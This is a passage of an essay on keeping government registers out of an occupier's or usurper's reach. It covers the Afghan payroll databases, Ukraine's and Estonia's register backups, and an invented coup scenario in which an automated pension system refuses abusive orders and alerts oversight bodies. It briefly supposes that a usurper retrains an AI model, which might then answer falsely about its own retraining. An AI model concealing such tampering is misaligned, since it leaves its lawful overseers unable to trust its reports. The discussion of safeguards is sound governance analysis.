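The payroll system for the army and police had the sound purpose of stopping commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who did not exist. Red Sky Alliance's *The Afghan biometric databases abandoned to the Taliban*, a reprint of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, reports that the system held about half a million records, each with at least 40 pieces of information. These included the names of a recruit's father, uncles and grandfathers, and of two tribal elders who had vouched for him. One police application form asked for favourite fruit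 and vegetables. Nobody had made a rule for deleting records when a soldier left the army or if the government fell.

It is unclear whether the Taliban got into this system. A UN employee told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had "unfettered access" to every government system. But a former government adviser said ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that they believed the United States had taken the servers out of the country. Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* later reported Taliban control of the payroll data as confirmed, which goes further than the evidence Human Rights Watch published.

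The evidence about the Supreme Court's smaller payroll system is more worrying, though it is indirect. One judge had fled before the Taliban came to her home on their first night in the city. They then went to her mother's house, whose address she said was recorded only in the court's system. All six judges Human Rights Watch interviewed thought the Taliban were using the system to find people.

Some Afghans had protected themselves by giving the state less information. Five of the six judges had not stated their profession when they registered for the national identity card, and a military commander had registered as a farmer. The Taliban also needed people who could run the systems. They detained two senior employees of one company to force it to keep maintaining its system, but the company refused.

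Ten days after the fall of Kabul, civil society groups published a letter through Access Now calling for the databases to be secured. According to Biometric Update's *Urgent call to erase biometric digital ID databases in Afghanistan*, their first proposed step was to shut systems down and securely erase the data wherever possible. This advice came too late for anyone who no longer controlled the servers. It was good advice for the army payroll, since the army no longer existed, but harder to follow for the national identity system, because Afghans needed their cards to get jobs and services.

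### State registers in Ukraine and Estonia

Ukraine had slightly more warning. A week before the invasion of February 2022, parliament passed a law that allowed state registers to move to cloud storage, according to dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*. Amazon then sent suitcase-sized storage devices, which officials used to carry government, tax, banking and property data out of the country. Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022) explains that Ukraine feared the Russians might destroy or abuse the data. After about four months, Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* counted more than 10 million gigabytes from 42 government authorities, as well as universities and others.

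A copy abroad protects data from destruction, but a computer in an occupied town hall can still open the register. To prevent this, Ukraine's justice ministry approved a list on 1 April 2022 of territories where access to state registers was suspended. As the European Business Association summarised it, the list came to include all of the Donetsk, Luhansk and Kherson regions, Crimea, and parts of three other regions. Elsewhere in the country, only a limited number of notaries could register transactions in valuable property and keep full access, according to CMS's *Ukraine further simplifies notarial and state registration procedures*.

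Russian troops in Kherson therefore could not simply force a local notary to record them as the owners of somebody's flat in the Ukrainian register. But a local family could not use that notary to register an honest sale or inheritance either. That loss was acceptable for property transactions, which can usually wait, but would not have been for pensions.

Moving data out of an occupier's reach also does not keep a service running. On 19 December 2024 a Russian cyberattack led Ukraine to suspend all the justice ministry's registers. The government said the data were safe and repairs would take at least two weeks. Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine* (2025) records that the last critical registers returned on 20 January, and that most property transactions had stopped in the meantime. Officials continued to register births, deaths and marriages on paper, according to UNN's *Restoration of state registers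 after Russian cyberattack continues*. They could do this because they still knew how to register a birth without a computer. Staff in an office that an AI system has run for ten years may not know how to do its work by hand.

In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important databases, including the population and land registers, in a data centre there. Estonia controls the servers, and the room has protection similar to an embassy's, so Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. If a foreign army occupied Tallinn, a government in exile could still use the copies to prove who was a citizen and who owned each house, whereas the Dutch ministers in London had no comparable backup in 1940.

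The arrangement leaves the original databases in Estonia, so someone would have to cut access to them or destroy them before the occupier arrived. It also works better against a foreign army than against a domestic usurper, because after a coup the new minister in Tallinn would claim to speak for Estonia, and Luxembourg would have to decide whose permission counted.

### An invented benefits system after a coup

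Imagine an automated system that pays 500,000 pensioners. It has a fixed list of permitted tasks, and any change to its rules needs approval from three of five bodies: the benefits office, the finance ministry, the audit office, a court and the ombudsman. An office abroad receives copies of serious alerts. On 1 March a general dissolves parliament and takes over the ministry. The system does not try to judge whether he is the lawful ruler. The general gives five orders.

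| Order | What the system does | What it logs | Whom it alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the March pensions | Pays them | Each payment and the rule behind it | Nobody |
| Add 20 euros a month for heating | Pays it for 90 days once three bodies approve | The new rule and who approved it | The five bodies |
| Stop the pension of anyone who does not renew it in person | Keeps paying unless three bodies approve | The order and how many people might lose their pension | The five bodies and the office abroad |
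| Give the security police the addresses of 400 named critics | Refuses | The request and the account that sent it, without the 400 names | The five bodies and the office abroad |
| Strike a religious minority from the rolls | Refuses and keeps paying | The order and the account that sent it | The five bodies, the office abroad and the public |

The order to renew in person is the most difficult, because it resembles both a normal fraud check and Rauter's ration card. Suppose 20,000 pensioners fail to appear. Of these, 4,000 have died and relatives are collecting their pensions, 15,000 are too ill to come, and 1,000 are hiding from the general. The check would save money, but four out of five of the pensions it stopped would be valid, and the police would have a list of names to investigate. The approving bodies could ask for a check against death certificates instead, which would find most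 of the false claims without making anyone appear.

The refusal to give out addresses needs a narrow exception, since lawful police sometimes have to find a suspect. The system could release one address per court warrant, with a limit of ten a day. If the general appointed obedient judges, they could still sign 400 warrants, but he would need 40 days to get all the addresses, which would give some of the critics time to move. The log of refused requests leaves out the critics' names so that it doesn't become another list of opponents.

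The alerts are useful only if they reach somebody who can act. Forethought wants American government systems to report suspicious AI behaviour automatically to oversight bodies, ideally courts or committees of Congress. A usurper may have closed these bodies, which is why the invented system also reports abroad. He could cut that connection too, so the office abroad should expect a routine daily message and treat a missing one as an alarm.

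### How the technical limits fail

Schneier and Sanders (2025) warn in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* that a single change to an AI system's instructions could turn an automated welfare programme against one group. Requiring several people to approve such a change makes it harder, but the usurper can replace them, or they may sign whatever they receive. A government could also require more signatures for changes that take money away from people than for changes that give them more, but a bonus for members of the usurper's militia would then need fewer signatures.

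**Keeping data apart by purpose** means that the pension office holds bank details but no record of religion, and cannot search the hospital's files. Afghanistan had some of this protection by accident. An expert quoted by Red Sky Alliance suspected that the army payroll system still did not work very well, which was "probably a good thing". But a usurper can later match separate files by name and date of birth, and Jacob Lentz's inspectorate was willing to look for Jews by the sound of their names. It is safer not to collect information that a service does not need, such as the name of a soldier's grandfather in a payroll system.

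**Split control of keys** protects encrypted data by dividing the key among several people. In a common method, invented by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, the key is the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each keyholder receives one other point on the curve. Take the curve *y* = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*², in which the key is 7. Its points at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 are 12, 23 and 40. Anyone with three points can work out the curve and find the key, but curves of this kind can pass through any two of the points and cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes guessing useless.)

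Suppose there are five keyholders, any three of whom can unlock the data, and each has a 30 percent chance of giving in to threats. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three give in is about 16 percent, roughly half the risk with a single keyholder. If all five work in the same building, the usurper can arrest them together and most of this advantage disappears, so some of them should live abroad. Split keys protect archives and backups much better than data in daily use, because a system that pays pensions every day has to decrypt the bank details every day, and whoever controls the running machine may be able to read them.

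Authorisations that expire would force a usurper to keep asking for powers. For example, the permission to release addresses might lapse after 30 days unless a parliamentary committee renewed it. But a lawful government may also be unable to renew an authorisation. The Dutch parliament, for instance, could not meet in 1940. So only powers to search for people or exclude them should expire, and pensions should continue under the last approved rules. The system should also check the time against an outside source, because otherwise a usurper could set its clock back to keep authorisations from expiring.

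A fixed list of permitted tasks blocks abuses that nobody thought of, which a list of forbidden tasks can't do, but it also blocks unforeseen useful work, such as emergency payments after a flood. A usurper can also combine permitted actions into an abuse. If staff may pause a pension while they check for fraud, he can have them pause every pension in one neighbourhood. The system therefore also needs limits on how many people a task can affect at once.

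A usurper who controls the machines can eventually remove all these limits by replacing the software, but the limits force him to act openly when one quiet instruction might otherwise have been enough.

### Handing the system back

When a lawful government returns, it has to find out what the system did in its absence. A tamper-evident log makes this easier. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. A usurper could recalculate all the codes, but they would not match the copies that the system had sent abroad each day. The log does not record what people did outside the system. If the general's staff removed a disk from the server and copied the pension files from it, there might be no entry.

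The government should then restore the rules, but not the records, from before the coup. In the invented example, restoring the entire 28 February database would put dead pensioners back on the rolls and remove everyone who had since retired. Restoring only the rules would end the general's changes and keep these ordinary updates. If an AI model runs the system, the government should also replace the model with a copy stored out of the usurper's reach. Asking the old model whether anyone had retrained it would prove little, since the retraining could also have changed its answer.

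Most payments should stand, for much the same reason that courts upheld marriages under unlawful regimes. Suppose the general ruled for six months and the approving bodies renewed the heating supplement throughout. Pensioners should keep the 60 million euros they received, because they needed the heating and had no part in the coup. If he replaced the software in the fifth month and stopped the pensions of 3,000 members of the minority, each worth 1,000 euros a month, the state owes them 6 million euros for the last two months. The government should stop bonuses to his militia at once, and can ask a court whether to recover those already paid.

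The Netherlands made a similar distinction with the second ration card. After the liberation, the government kept the card but replaced the occupier's detailed regulations with much simpler ones. It repealed the last of the rules on 1 January 1950. Otto Frank, Anne's father, used his card legally after he came back from Auschwitz.
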